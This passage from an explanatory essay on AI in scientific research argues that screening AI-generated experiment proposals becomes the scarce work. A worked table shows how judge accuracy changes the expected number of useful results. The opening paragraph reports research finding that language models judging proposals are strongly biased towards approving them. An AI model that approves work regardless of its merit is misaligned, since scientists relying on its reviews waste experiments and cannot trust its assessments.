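Asking a second language model to review the plan is easy, but its approval means little. Kanke cites research showing that language models are strongly biased towards approval when judging whether a proposal is sound. Asking for a numerical prediction and a specific result that would count against the hypothesis is more demanding. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down such predictions and set conditions for stopping a run early. It became about 1.4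 times as efficient, though the difference could be due to chance and the extra thinking may have helped in other ways.

### Why choosing becomes the scarce work

Once an assistant can write a plausible proposal in a minute, a laboratory can have hundreds of them. Anthropic describes the question that remains as "Which of these experiments is worth running?" Suppose a laboratory has 200 proposals, of which ten would lead to a useful result, and it can run 20 experiments a year. The number of useful results then depends on how well someone, or some program, can screen the proposals:

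| Screening | Proposals approved | Useful ones among them | Expected useful results from 20 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Approves 90% of the useful proposals and 80% of the others | 161 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Approves 90% of the useful proposals and 20% of the others | 47 | 9 | 3.8 |

A judge that approves almost everything is hardly better than picking at random, even though it approves nine of the ten useful proposals. Generating 400 or 4,000 proposals of the same quality would not change the last column, but would add to the reading. At 15 minutes each, a scientist needs 50 hours to read 200 proposals properly and 1,000 hours to read 4,000.

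The most original proposals are likely to be the hardest to judge. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*, an investor's essay, reports a review of 850 claims made by Kosmos, the data-analysis system related to Robin. Experts judged that the evidence supported 85.5% of the claims drawn from data, but only about 60% of the hypotheses that connected different fields. A laboratory that avoided the second group to reduce failures would probably also miss the ideas most likely to be new.

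Some of this judgement can come from experience, if the laboratory keeps the right records. For each proposal, the laboratory could record who or what suggested it, the probability of success the assistant and the scientist each gave it, and what happened. After 50 or 100 experiments, the laboratory could see whether proposals rated at 70% succeeded about 70% of the time, and whose ratings deserved more weight. If each experiment takes half a year, one laboratory could need decades to collect that many records, so laboratories would have to pool them, including the failures they now seldom publish.
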